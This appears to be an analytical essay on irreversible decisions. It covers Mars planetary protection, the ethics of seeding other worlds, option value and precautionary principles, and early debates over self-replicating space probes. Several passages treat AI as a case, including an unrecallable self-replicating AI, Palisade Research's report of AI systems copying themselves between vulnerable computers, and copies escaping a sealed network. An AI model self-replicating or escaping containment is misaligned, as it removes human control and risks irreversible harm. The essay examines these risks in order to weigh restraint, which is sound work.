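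The standard may be too lenient for Mars. An average over billions of years overstates today's natural rate, because impacts were much more common in the early solar system. Organisms also face less harm on a spacecraft than in a meteorite. The National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions* notes that known Martian meteorites took at least 350,000 years to reach Earth, whereas a spacecraft would take less than a year and keep its samples in protective containers. Nobody knows whether a living organism has ever travelled naturally between the two planets.

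Natural exchange of material between planets may also have done harm. Many extinctions on Earth have no known cause, and the National Academies say it is impossible to prove that meteorites from another planet never affected life here. Contamination by people adds to the natural risk. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Invasion from the blue planet* notes that some philosophers would also object on moral grounds that people can choose whether to endanger a biosphere, so the fact that a meteorite might have done the same damage does not excuse them.

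Fairén and his co-author Dirk Schulze-Makuch argue that cleaning spacecraft is unnecessary if Earth life cannot thrive on Mars, and that if it can, meteorites have most likely already taken it there. But Earth life might thrive only in places that meteorites rarely reach, such as an aquifer that a drill could open. Even microbes that never grow could mislead an instrument, and Fairén would still keep some sterilisation for missions that look for life.

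### What removal would repair

Contamination with Earth microbes could destroy native life, obscure the evidence for it, or end a world's pristine state. Removing the microbes would undo some of these harms more fully than others.

Removing Earth microbes early enough could save native organisms, but it could not bring back a species that the microbes had already wiped out. According to Scientific American's *Is NASA Too Worried about Contaminating Mars?*, Fairén and Schulze-Makuch think such an extinction is unlikely because Martian life would easily fight off invaders poorly adapted to Mars. This is plausible, but nobody can test it without finding Martian life first.

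Removing the microbes would only partly restore the evidence, since dead microbes leave traces too. Baqué, Backhaus and colleagues (2022), in *Biosignature stability in space enables their use for life detection on Mars*, kept seven biological molecules in Mars-like conditions outside the International Space Station for 469 days. They could still detect three of the seven after exposure to ultraviolet light, and all seven in shielded samples. Related experiments detected pigments in dead organisms. If a clean-up killed the microbes but left their remains, those remains could still mislead a later search for life.

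Scientists can sometimes use good records to identify contamination they cannot remove. *Inhabited or Uninhabited?* describes how researchers have identified contamination in meteorites by comparing amino acids in the meteorites with those at the site where they were found. The lists of organic materials that COSPAR asks Mars missions to keep could help scientists in the same way.

No clean-up can restore a pristine state, because a planet that people have cleaned is no longer untouched. *The case for Mars terraforming research* mentions the view that Mars should remain a wilderness whether or not it has life. On that view, people have already caused this loss on Mars, where spacecraft have been landing and crashing since the early 1970s. The loss of a pristine state is the only one of the three losses that is irreversible everywhere, but it may matter to the fewest people.

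Whether the other harms can be undone depends on the place and on whether Earth microbes would grow there, which is uncertain. Space agencies take precautions despite this uncertainty, so planetary protection is a precedent for restraint when a release might be irreversible, even if nobody has shown that it would be.

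## Seeding other worlds on purpose

Directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other worlds with life, reverses the aim of planetary protection. The builders of a seeding mission would choose the hardiest microbes and send them to places where they might thrive. McKay's plan for cleaning up Mars relies on the microbes there staying dormant, but a seeding mission succeeds only if its microbes multiply, which would also make them hard to remove.

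### From a hypothesis to a proposal

The modern debate began when Crick and Orgel (1973) suggested, in *Directed Panspermia*, that life on Earth might have started with microbes sent by an alien civilisation in an unmanned spacecraft. They reasoned that if humans would soon be able to infect a lifeless planet around another star, an older civilisation could have infected Earth. A craft moving at a thousandth of the speed of light could reach most planets in the galaxy within about 100 million years. They thought the evidence was too weak to say how likely any of this was.

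They guessed that people might seed planets out of "missionary zeal", especially if they came to believe they were alone in the galaxy. But they strongly advised against doing so until people had learned far more about how likely life is to develop on planets around other stars.

The chemist Michael Mautner has argued since the 1970s for seeding other planetary systems with life. Mautner (1997), in *Directed Panspermia. 3. Strategies and Motivations for Seeding Star-Forming Clouds*, proposed launching swarms of milligram-sized packets towards clouds of gas where stars and planets are forming. Each packet would have a small sail, and sunlight would accelerate it to one two-thousandth of the speed of light, so reaching his example, a cloud 520 light years away, would take about a million years. Dense gas would slow the packets, and they would break up into capsules of about a million freeze-dried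 microbes each. Mautner estimated that only one capsule in ten trillion would end up on a planet, so seeding a single newly forming system would take about 110 tonnes of capsules. He would include some simple multicellular organisms to speed up the evolution of higher life.

### The value of life and insurance against extinction

Mautner argues for seeding other worlds on the grounds that life is valuable in itself. Mautner's *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009) argues that all organisms behave as if their purpose were to survive and reproduce, and that humans, as organisms, share this purpose and should spread life. The argument is weak where it moves from what organisms do to what people ought to do, since the fact that rabbits tend to multiply doesn't give anyone a duty to help them. Some people want to keep space pristine, and Mautner replies that seeding a few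 hundred planetary systems would leave hundreds of billions of stars untouched.

In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, the philosopher Oskari Sivula (2022) argues that people have a duty to spread life unless stronger reasons count against it. The argument does not depend on life having a purpose. It starts from the estimate that Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, whereas some small red stars will shine for trillions. If it is better for life to exist than not, and if life is rare in the galaxy, then starting it elsewhere could do enormous good. Humans may also be the only species on Earth that ever becomes able to do this, and they might die out first.

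Sivula adapts a well-known thought experiment to show that life matters apart from its use to people. The last person alive knows that all other life will painlessly die out after her. She could save some of it with a fair amount of effort, but decides not to bother. Her choice harms no human being, yet Sivula expects most people to think it wrong.

His argument draws on longtermism, the view that anyone who wants to do the most good should try to influence the distant future. Because life could continue for billions of years, even a small chance that Earth's life is alone might justify seeding. How strong the case is depends on what has value:

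- If only humans matter in themselves, there is little reason to seed planets that people cannot reach, and the money might be better spent on preventing human extinction.
- If complex or sentient life matters, seeding looks good wherever such life is rare, even if bacteria are common.
- If every organism matters, the case is strongest in an empty galaxy. In a galaxy already full of life, adding more might achieve little.

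Seeding would therefore protect life from extinction, but a colony of bacteria 500 light years away would not help humans facing a pandemic or a nuclear war.

### Harm to native life

A 2022 paper by McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden discussed using passing interstellar comets to carry microbes to other stars. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* (2022), they warned that a planet that looks lifeless might have native life that is too sparse to notice or that leaves traces astronomers do not recognise. Nobody can predict a comet's path over the long periods involved, so a comet that seeds a barren planet could also go on to contaminate an inhabited one.

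Seeders could reduce the danger by choosing targets where life is unlikely to exist. Mautner's clouds of newly forming planets are one option. Sivula describes a proposal by the physicist Claudius Gros to target planets of small red stars where early oxygen may have prevented life from starting but would not stop introduced life from thriving. A probe could also look for life on arrival and abort its mission if it found any. Sivula thinks technology could eventually answer this objection. But seeding newly forming planets could prevent native life from arising later on some of them.

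### The suffering of animals that may evolve

Seeding an empty planet could do great harm even if the mission succeeded completely. *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (O'Brien, 2021) considers what would follow if descendants of the microbes sent there evolved into animals that can feel. Wild animals on Earth suffer a great deal, and O'Brien traces this to features of natural selection that would operate on a seeded planet too.

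One such feature is the overproduction of young. Sivula notes that a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a breeding season. In a stable population, an average of only two of a pair's lifetime offspring survive to replace them. Many of the others die before they become sentient, but most of the rest starve or are eaten. Evolution may also favour pain. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that pain steers animals away from injury and cites evidence that punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward.

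Some researchers think that wild animals' lives contain more pleasure than suffering. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* finds their evidence weak. But nobody has a reliable way to add up the feelings of fish and frogs, so the view that suffering outweighs pleasure is also uncertain. People also disagree about whether any amount of pleasure could make up for the worst agony.

Another reply, that this pessimism would justify wiping out the wildlife on Earth, fails because killing existing animals differs morally from declining to create new ones. Similarly, someone who thinks it wrong to conceive a child and then abandon it need not want to kill orphans.

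Sivula considers suffering a harder problem than harm to native life. He wants research on whether suffering dominates in nature, whether it would dominate on a seeded planet, and whether seeders could reduce it. He says humanity should abstain from seeding until that research is done. In his dissertation, *Essays in space ethics* (2025), he still finds "compelling reasons" to use directed panspermia to safeguard life, but he urges caution because the result could be extremely good or extremely bad.

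### Soryl and Sandberg's assessment

In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) reach a similar conclusion and estimate what would be lost by waiting. They think seeding may soon be feasible. According to Centauri Dreams, they believe a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores would be enough, with a simple opening mechanism that needs no electronics. When dried and frozen, the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* can survive a radiation dose equal to hundreds of millions of years of Earth's natural background. Genetic changes might also make evolution on the new planet about a thousand times faster. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects that small nations and wealthy individuals will be able to afford seeding.

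Soryl and Sandberg compare two ethical theories that Sandberg describes as extremes, with most other views between them. According to biocentrism, life is valuable in itself, so each newly living planet is a gain. According to welfarism, only well-being counts, so a seeded planet is good only if the beings that evolve there have good lives. Sandberg says he leans towards one and Soryl towards the other.

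Suppose a programme seeds a thousand planets and animals evolve on ten of them. A biocentrist would count a thousand successes, while a welfarist would look mainly at the ten planets with animals. Total welfare there could be hugely positive or hugely negative, depending on whether the average life is slightly good or slightly bad. Seeding ten times as many planets would make the total about ten times larger, but the welfarist still wouldn't know whether it was good or bad.

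The same uncertainty affects whether delay is bad. Soryl and Sandberg calculate that the accelerating expansion of the universe puts about three galaxies, with roughly a billion potentially habitable planets, permanently out of reach each year. A biocentrist would see each of those planets as a lost chance to create a living world, but a welfarist who expects wild animals to suffer more than they flourish would be glad that nobody can seed them.

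Soryl and Sandberg recommend a temporary moratorium, citing uncertainty about the facts and the ethics, the possibility that seeding is irreversible, and the lack of global coordination. In the passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, the moratorium would cover developing the technology as well as using it, and would last at least until a clear strategy exists to avoid the risk of "astronomical suffering". They also want widespread agreement before anyone goes ahead.

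Their abstract sets a more demanding condition, that people should wait until they "can predict its long-term outcomes". Nobody may ever be able to predict billions of years of evolution, so a moratorium with that condition could become permanent. That would conflict with Sandberg's own warning that people cannot wait too long.

### Can people seed later but not undo it?

The case for waiting is that people who hold back can still seed a planet later, while seeding it may be impossible to reverse. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* adds that the new biosphere could be even more resilient than Earth's, since its designers would have chosen organisms that are hard to kill.

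Some attempts would fail and leave nothing to undo. Universe Today's *We Could Spread Life to the Milky Way With Comets* reports the argument that life depends on a planet-wide web of organisms, so a few microbes might not establish themselves on a barren world. Senders might also be able to catch a single slow probe with a faster one before it arrived, but they could hardly retrieve a swarm of milligram packets.

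To undo the mission once life had spread across a planet, senders would need some way to destroy that life. Centauri Dreams mentions a possible "kill switch" for seeded life that turns out to threaten native organisms. But if a mutation disabled the switch in some microbes, they would survive and their descendants could repopulate the planet. If animals had already evolved, using the switch would also mean killing them, which even someone who regretted their creation might refuse to do. Undoing the mission would therefore become harder to carry out and to justify over time.

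The other half of the asymmetry is the claim that people can always seed later, which is weaker. Sivula cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of not surviving the next century. If that is right, and if seeding is worthwhile and already feasible, waiting a century would lose about a sixth of its expected value.

The expansion of the universe matters far less. If a billion galaxies are still within reach, a century's delay loses 300 of them, or 0.00003 per cent. Even that loss applies only to craft that travel close to the speed of light, because nothing slower could reach those galaxies anyway. Mautner's capsules are too slow. They would take a million years to reach the nearest clouds, so waiting a century adds about 0.01 per cent to the time before arrival.

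Extinction is therefore the strongest reason to hurry, but seeding is not the only response to it. Reducing the risk of extinction also preserves the chance to seed planets later, and it benefits people in the meantime. Another option is to build the probes now and launch them only if a catastrophe seems imminent. Soryl and Sandberg's moratorium on development would rule this out. A sudden catastrophe might also leave no time to launch, and finished probes might tempt someone to send them early.

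As with Mars, a single actor could end the wait for everyone by going ahead. Mautner writes that individuals or small groups in space colonies could easily launch seeding missions.

Waiting is useful only if people learn something from it. Better telescopes may show how common life is, which Crick and Orgel wanted to know first. Observation alone will not settle whether a short, painful life is worth creating. But if people can resolve even some of their doubts within a few centuries, the delay would be short compared with the billions of years that a seeded biosphere might last.

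### No control and no consent

Senders can choose the first microbes but not what evolves from them. Even if a payload were designed to reduce suffering, its microbes would keep mutating, and natural selection would favour whatever reproduced best on the new planet, whether or not it suited the senders' purposes. Mautner hopes some of the descendants will become civilisations that spread life further, but those civilisations might seed planets the original senders would have left alone.

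The beings that evolved on a seeded planet could not have consented to being created. Children cannot consent to being born either, and most people do not think this makes having children wrong. O'Brien answers that those who create sentient beings have duties to them, which people who seed a planet cannot fulfil. Parents can feed a child and treat its illnesses, but those who seed a planet will be long dead before anything on it can feel pain, and they cannot arrange for anyone to help.

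## Why irreversibility matters to a decision

Philosophers who would postpone seeding and agencies that sterilise landers both argue that waiting keeps a choice open. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to put a value on keeping it open.

### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody knew how much it would be worth as wilderness. A planner who preserves the land can decide again when she knows more, but once she clears it, she can't use what she learns later. If she just compares the average benefits of developing and preserving the land and picks the larger, she treats today as her only chance to decide.

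She should therefore add something to the value of preserving the land. Economists call this addition quasi-option value, a form of option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible and the delay brings knowledge. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even a planner who cares only about average results should count it.

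### A worked example

Suppose a developer can launch a self-replicating AI that nobody could recall. There is a 95 per cent chance that it is safe and brings a benefit of 100, and a 5 per cent chance that it is harmful and causes a loss of 1,000. The expected value of launching now is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

Not launching is worth 0, so if the developer had to decide once and for all, she would launch.

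Now suppose that a few years of research would reveal whether the system is safe, but that the delay would take a tenth off the value of whatever followed. She would then launch only a safe system, and waiting would be worth

0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 0 = 85.5.

Waiting gives up 9.5 of expected benefit and avoids 50 of expected harm. Launching now is therefore a mistake, even though its expected value is positive.

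If the delay taught her nothing, she would face the same gamble later, with the benefit and the harm both a tenth smaller. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, less than the gamble's present value of 45, so she should launch now. The quasi-option value is the difference between 85.5 and 40.5, which is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting.

Waiting can be the better choice even if the research is imperfect. If tests catch a fraction d of harmful systems and never reject a safe one, waiting is worth 40.5 + 45d, which exceeds 45 when the tests catch more than one harmful system in ten. The developer also does not need to know the exact probability of harm. With perfect tests, waiting is better whenever that probability is above about 1 per cent, so someone who estimates it at 2 per cent and someone who estimates it at 20 per cent should both wait.

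Recall changes the calculation. Suppose that if the system proves harmful, the developer can recall it with probability q and limit the loss to 100. Launching now is then worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × [100q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 45 + 45q.

The value of launching now exceeds 85.5 only if q, the probability that a recall works, is greater than 0.9. A recall that works 80 per cent of the time would raise that value to only 81. If the harm from a failed recall were ten times as large, recall would have to work about 99 per cent of the time.

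The recall must also limit the loss. If a successful recall still left a loss of more than 190, waiting would be better however reliable the recall was. The 0.9 threshold depends on these invented numbers, including the benefit lost through delay. For example, if waiting destroyed more than about 53 per cent of the benefit, launching now would be right even without a recall.

### When learning favours acting first

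Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result does not extend to every choice about a dangerous product. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines decisions about how much of something to use, rather than whether to use it at all. In its model, people consume a good in two periods and may later find that it is toxic. The damage depends on the total that has built up, as with greenhouse gases. The paper compares two societies that hold the same beliefs about the danger, one of which expects to learn more from research before the second period. It examines whether that society should consume less in the first period.

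Expecting better information has two opposing effects on how much a society holds back now. The society can adjust its later consumption to the danger, so it will be better off on average and has less reason to hold back. But its later consumption will also vary more, because it will respond to the news, and people who save against an uncertain future would therefore hold back more.

Which effect is larger depends on v, the function that gives the satisfaction people get from consumption. Risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and prudence, the strength of the motive to save against uncertainty, is P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and his colleagues found that, for small risks and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, the prospect of learning favours restraint only if P > 2A. In a common family of functions, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption and γ is relative risk aversion, so the condition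 becomes γ < 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so it remains unclear whether people meet this condition.

In the model, irreversibility means that society cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, which limits later choices. This limit by itself always favours restraint, but the other effects can outweigh it. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when the damage was irreversible. With γ = 2, better information raised consumption when the damage was reversible and had mixed effects when it was irreversible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours restraint in more cases than economists had recognised, but may not do so when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

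The qualification matters less for an all-or-nothing launch. If nobody can do anything about a system after its release, later knowledge cannot improve the result of launching now. It can improve the result of waiting, and it cannot make that result worse for a developer who maximises expected utility, because she can always ignore it. Learning therefore never counts against waiting in this case, whatever her attitude to risk. A company deciding how many powerful open-weight models to publish is more like the people with the toxic good, because each model adds to the stock of copies that others hold.

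### What "irreversible" can mean

Writers on precaution often leave the word "irreversible" undefined. The philosopher Neil Manson's *The Concept of Irreversibility* analyses its use in work on sustainable development and the precautionary principle, and ends with advice on how to use it in environmental decisions. The difficulty, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out, is that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only one way.

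Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguished two narrower meanings. In the first, an act is irreversible if it removes options that people may later want. Arrow and Fisher's result depends on this meaning. In the second, a loss is irreversible because it differs in kind from ordinary losses and nothing else can replace what was lost.

A harmless program that copied itself forever would be irreversible in the first sense, but few people would mind. The loss of an untouched Mars better illustrates the second. Someone who thinks nothing could replace a pristine planet has a reason to leave it alone even if no further research is likely. The two senses therefore support different kinds of restraint. Option value justifies a delay while people are still learning, but an irreplaceable loss may justify a permanent ban.

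Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that some losses count as irreparable because people cannot do enough to repair them, or because outsiders cannot know whether the repair is enough. The second problem could affect the recall of an AI, because a developer who had deleted every copy she could find might still be unable to show that none survived in a refuge. In the worked example, she would not know whether her recall had succeeded until the copies either spread again or failed to.

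### Weak and strong precaution

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in what triggers them and what they then require. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein (2002) calls such weak versions sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle*. A regulator who followed the Rio version could not dismiss a proposed limit on launches merely because nobody had proved the harm, but could still reject it as too expensive.

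About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists defined a stronger version of the precautionary principle at a conference at Wingspread in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes their statement that when an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even without full proof of cause and effect. This version does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective, and it places the burden of proof on the people who propose the activity. For a launch, the developer would have to show that the system was safe to some agreed standard, though not with absolute certainty.

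Sunstein's own Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle is closer to Arrow and Fisher. It calls for people to give up some benefit, as a premium, to keep things as they are and so stay flexible while they gather information. It applies where a loss may be irreversible and people expect to learn more. In the worked example, the premium is the 9.5 of benefit that the developer gives up by waiting, and she should be willing to give up as much as 50. Once research could provide no more information, this reason to wait would disappear.

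The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a "core" principle for cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities. It uses the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Applied everywhere, maximin would be absurdly cautious. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it prefers an option that pays 7 or 6 to one that pays 15 or 5, even if the 15 is almost certain. Gardiner therefore limits it, with conditions adapted from John Rawls, to cases where

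- nobody can estimate the likelihood of the outcomes with any confidence;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes; and
- the threats are realistic.

In the worked example, the worst result of launching is a loss of 1,000 and the worst result of never launching is 0. If the probabilities were unknown and its other conditions held, Gardiner's principle would rule out the launch even if nobody learned anything by waiting. It could therefore support restraint where option value does not.

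The second condition is hard to meet, because people who want to launch a replicator usually care a lot about what they could gain. Someone who thinks that seeding could bring life to a thousand planets would not consider an empty galaxy nearly as good. The fourth condition excludes far-fetched fears. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, reports that all scholars in the field seem to accept a limit like this. Palisade Research's experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves between vulnerable computers, which makes that part of the threat realistic, but they do not show that the copies would cause a catastrophe.

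Some philosophers doubt that precaution has a core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices in navigation together match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case so much attention. The first is that people who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable, and the second is that people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. The difference affects how long a restriction on launches should last. Research that established a low probability of disaster could end a restriction based on the first reason, but a known, small chance of disaster might be enough to keep one based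 on the second in place.

The philosopher Daniel Steel's account of the precautionary principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, begins with the rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. Officials then form a specific version of the principle by choosing a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. Steel limits their choices by requiring proportionality. The precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version that recommends it must not also recommend against it. It must also be efficient, meaning that it is the cheapest of the consistent precautions.

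Suppose officials want to prevent a permanent loss of human control over AI. They could ban self-replicating systems forever, delay a launch until tests are complete, or allow copying only inside a sealed network. If the sealed network protected people as well as the ban did and cost less, Steel's principle would favour the network. If copies could escape the network, officials would have to consider a costlier precaution.

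### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection to a strong precautionary principle is that it would paralyse anyone who followed it. The principle requires regulators to act against every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Regulation creates such risks too, so the principle would forbid both regulating and not regulating.

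Irreversibility seems to make the problem worse. If delaying an AI system delays a cure, a patient who dies in the meantime is lost as permanently as someone killed by a harmful system. Inaction can also have lasting effects on the environment, as when governments do nothing and greenhouse gases accumulate. Restraint can involve permanent costs too, such as money spent on equipment with no other use.

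The economist Alan Randall replies that the objection depends on two assumptions, that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and Steel's consistency requirement rules out a precaution that the same version would condemn. In the worked example, either choice involves a permanent loss, but the loss from waiting is 9.5, while launching risks a loss of 50.

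Arrow and Fisher's approach suggests a further reply. A developer who waits a year cannot get that year back, but she can still choose whether to launch, which she cannot do after an unrecallable launch. This difference remains even though every loss is irreversible in Sunstein's broadest sense. The reply fails if waiting also removes that choice, as it would if humanity died out before it could seed other planets.

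Critics also say that precaution stifles innovation, which works by trial and error. That is a good argument when people can correct their mistakes, but a launch that cannot be recalled allows no second trial. Steel looked at cases that critics had described as excessive precaution. He found that governments had often imposed no regulation at all, and that the rules they did impose were mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This suggests that regulators have more often acted too late than too early. His findings are weaker evidence about the harm of banning a major technology, which is a much heavier restriction than a label.

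According to the OECD's *The PP and innovation*, the precautionary principle risks causing paralysis especially when senior decision-makers use it to answer yes or no. Choosing among several kinds of release, including some that can be recalled, leaves more room for a consistent answer.

Another objection is that the principle is unnecessary because ordinary expected-value reasoning already allows for caution. The philosopher Greg Bognar argued this against Gardiner, proposing that people who do not know the probabilities should treat the outcomes as equally likely. The worked example partly supports the objection, since it justifies waiting without any precautionary principle. But its answer changes when the chance of harm falls below about 1 per cent, so the developer should wait if the chance is 2 per cent and launch if it is half a per cent. For a new kind of replicator, nobody could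 reliably tell which of those estimates was right. A precautionary principle could guide her by providing a default when the estimate is too poor to decide the matter.

### Economic models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI in a mathematical model. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. If a disaster occurs, only some sectors can switch back. The damage in each sector grows with the technology's capabilities.

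The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that none will occur. In the paper's main example, the technology initially has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, that chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40.

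A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss from being trapped. That expected loss is μ × λ × η × the loss if it is trapped, where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. At the start, μ is 0.2, λ is 0.05 and η is 0.5, so their product is 0.5 per cent a year.

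The best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and then faster. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 43 years. The formula implies that only about 3 per cent of sectors should have switched after 20 years, and about 78 per cent after 40. If no sector could switch back after a disaster, the most dangerous sector should switch after about 53 years instead of 43.

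A better technology can justify even slower adoption. When the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. This is partly because the possible damage grows faster too, and partly because faster growth makes the distant future worth more today, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Faster growth favours slower adoption only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, it favours faster adoption.

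These results depend on strong assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, or might increase the risk. In the model, people also care only about average outcomes, and nobody can prevent misuse. Acemoglu and Lensman write that faster adoption might be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

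Two other models can't be used to estimate the value of waiting to find out more, because the people in them don't learn about the danger over time. Acemoglu and Lensman describe one by the economist Charles Jones, in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. Whether people should use it depends largely on how risk-averse they are and whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives. In the other, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, extinction risk rises as consumption grows, until society shifts enough research into reducing it.

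A central question for AI is whether people learn more from delay or from use. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) argues for more small experiments, to find harms while people can still limit the damage, and for ways to make AI adoption more reversible. If harms appear only in use, a delay without experiments is like the case in the worked example where waiting is worth 40.5. But an experiment with a replicator stays small only if its copies cannot escape, so the developer would have to run it in a sealed network.

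Acemoglu and Lensman's policy advice also applies only partly to self-replicating AI. In their model, private companies adopt a technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and regulators could improve on this by letting low-risk sectors use it freely while keeping it out of the most dangerous ones for a time. That works for a technology that stays where people put it, but a self-replicating AI launched in a low-risk sector could copy itself onto computers in a hospital or a power company whose owners never decided to adopt it.

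## The earlier debate on self-replicating space probes

In the early 1980s, long before any AI could copy itself, physicists and astronomers argued over whether a sensible civilisation would ever launch a space probe that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds at each star. They were debating what aliens would do, and the case against building such probes was that their makers might lose control of them.

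### Von Neumann's machine and Tipler's probe

John von Neumann began with a universal constructor, a machine that can build any other machine if it has the materials and a set of instructions. Hein and Baxter write this as

I_b + M_a → M_b,

where machine M_a follows instructions I_b to build machine M_b. If the instructions describe M_a itself, the result is a second M_a. But this second machine could not reproduce, because it would have no instructions of its own. Von Neumann's solution was to use the instructions twice. The machine first follows them to build its offspring, then copies them and attaches the copy.

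Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, describes von Neumann's simplest example of a self-reproducing machine, a box of 80 by 400 grid squares with a tail of instructions 150,000 squares long. If the machine miscopies the tail, its offspring may pass the mistake on, much as an organism passes on a mutation.

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), Michael Arbib was the first to suggest self-replicating probes in the scientific literature, in 1974. Freitas then sketched a probe, REPRO. It would weigh about 10 million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, and take about 50 years to reach Barnard's star, one of the Sun's nearest neighbours. There it would land a 443-tonne package on a moon of a giant planet. Over 500 years the package would grow into a factory, which would then produce one new probe every 500 years, using fuel from the planet's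 atmosphere.

The physicist Frank Tipler used the same idea in 1980 to argue that humans are alone in the galaxy. A civilisation would have to pay for only the first few probes, because their copies would visit the other stars "with no further expense to the original species", according to a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Tipler calculated that the probes could fill the galaxy within 300 million years, a small fraction of its age. Since no such probe seems to be here, he concluded that no other civilisation exists in the galaxy.

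The astronomer Frank Drake objected that Tipler had assumed "the possible to be the inevitable". In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of letters in *Physics Today* (1982), Drake doubted that anyone would pay for a mission that might achieve something in 100,000 years.

### Sagan and Newman's warning

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued instead that probes were absent because wise civilisations would refuse to build them. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, they thought such machines were too much like viruses and a danger both to their makers and to any species the probes met.

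Wiley (2011) explains in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that Sagan and Newman thought a mutation might lead a probe to destroy its makers' home world, or might remove the limit on how many copies it makes. In the second case, its descendants would inherit the fault and could multiply until they had turned all the galaxy's matter into probes.

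The descendants of a single faulty probe would match the mass of the Milky Way's stars after only about 100 doublings, since the stars together weigh very roughly 10⁴¹ kilograms and one of Freitas's probes weighs about 10¹⁰. Travel times would slow this growth, and nobody knows how a machine could mine a star, but a swarm could do great harm long before it reached that size.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had raised a similar worry in his letter to *Physics Today*, arguing that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines and that no method of copying is perfectly reliable. He expected any civilisation that launched them anyway to keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home (roughly a thousand light years).

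Sagan and Newman's argument is weak as an explanation for the absence of probes, because it requires every civilisation to be prudent, and a single exception could have filled the galaxy by now. The argument is stronger as advice against launching probes, since a launch can be reckless whether or not anyone else would do the same. The lack of visible probes is also not evidence that they are safe. Perhaps nobody has ever built one, and if a runaway swarm had reached Earth, people might not be here to notice.

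### Whether machines have to mutate

Tipler had already discussed mutation in 1980. According to Wiley, he conceded the danger but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan for errors and could design the probe so that any altered copy would be stillborn.

Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to catch copying errors. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. Before switching on a new probe, its parent would calculate the checksum of the copied instructions and scrap the copy if the number was wrong.

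This check works extremely well against random damage. A good 64-bit checksum has about 18 billion billion possible values, so a randomly damaged file has only one chance in that many of producing the right one. If probes made 100 billion copies, roughly one for each star in the galaxy, and every copy were damaged, the chance that even one would pass the check is about 5 in a billion. This assumes that the checking equipment works, so designers would want several independent checks.

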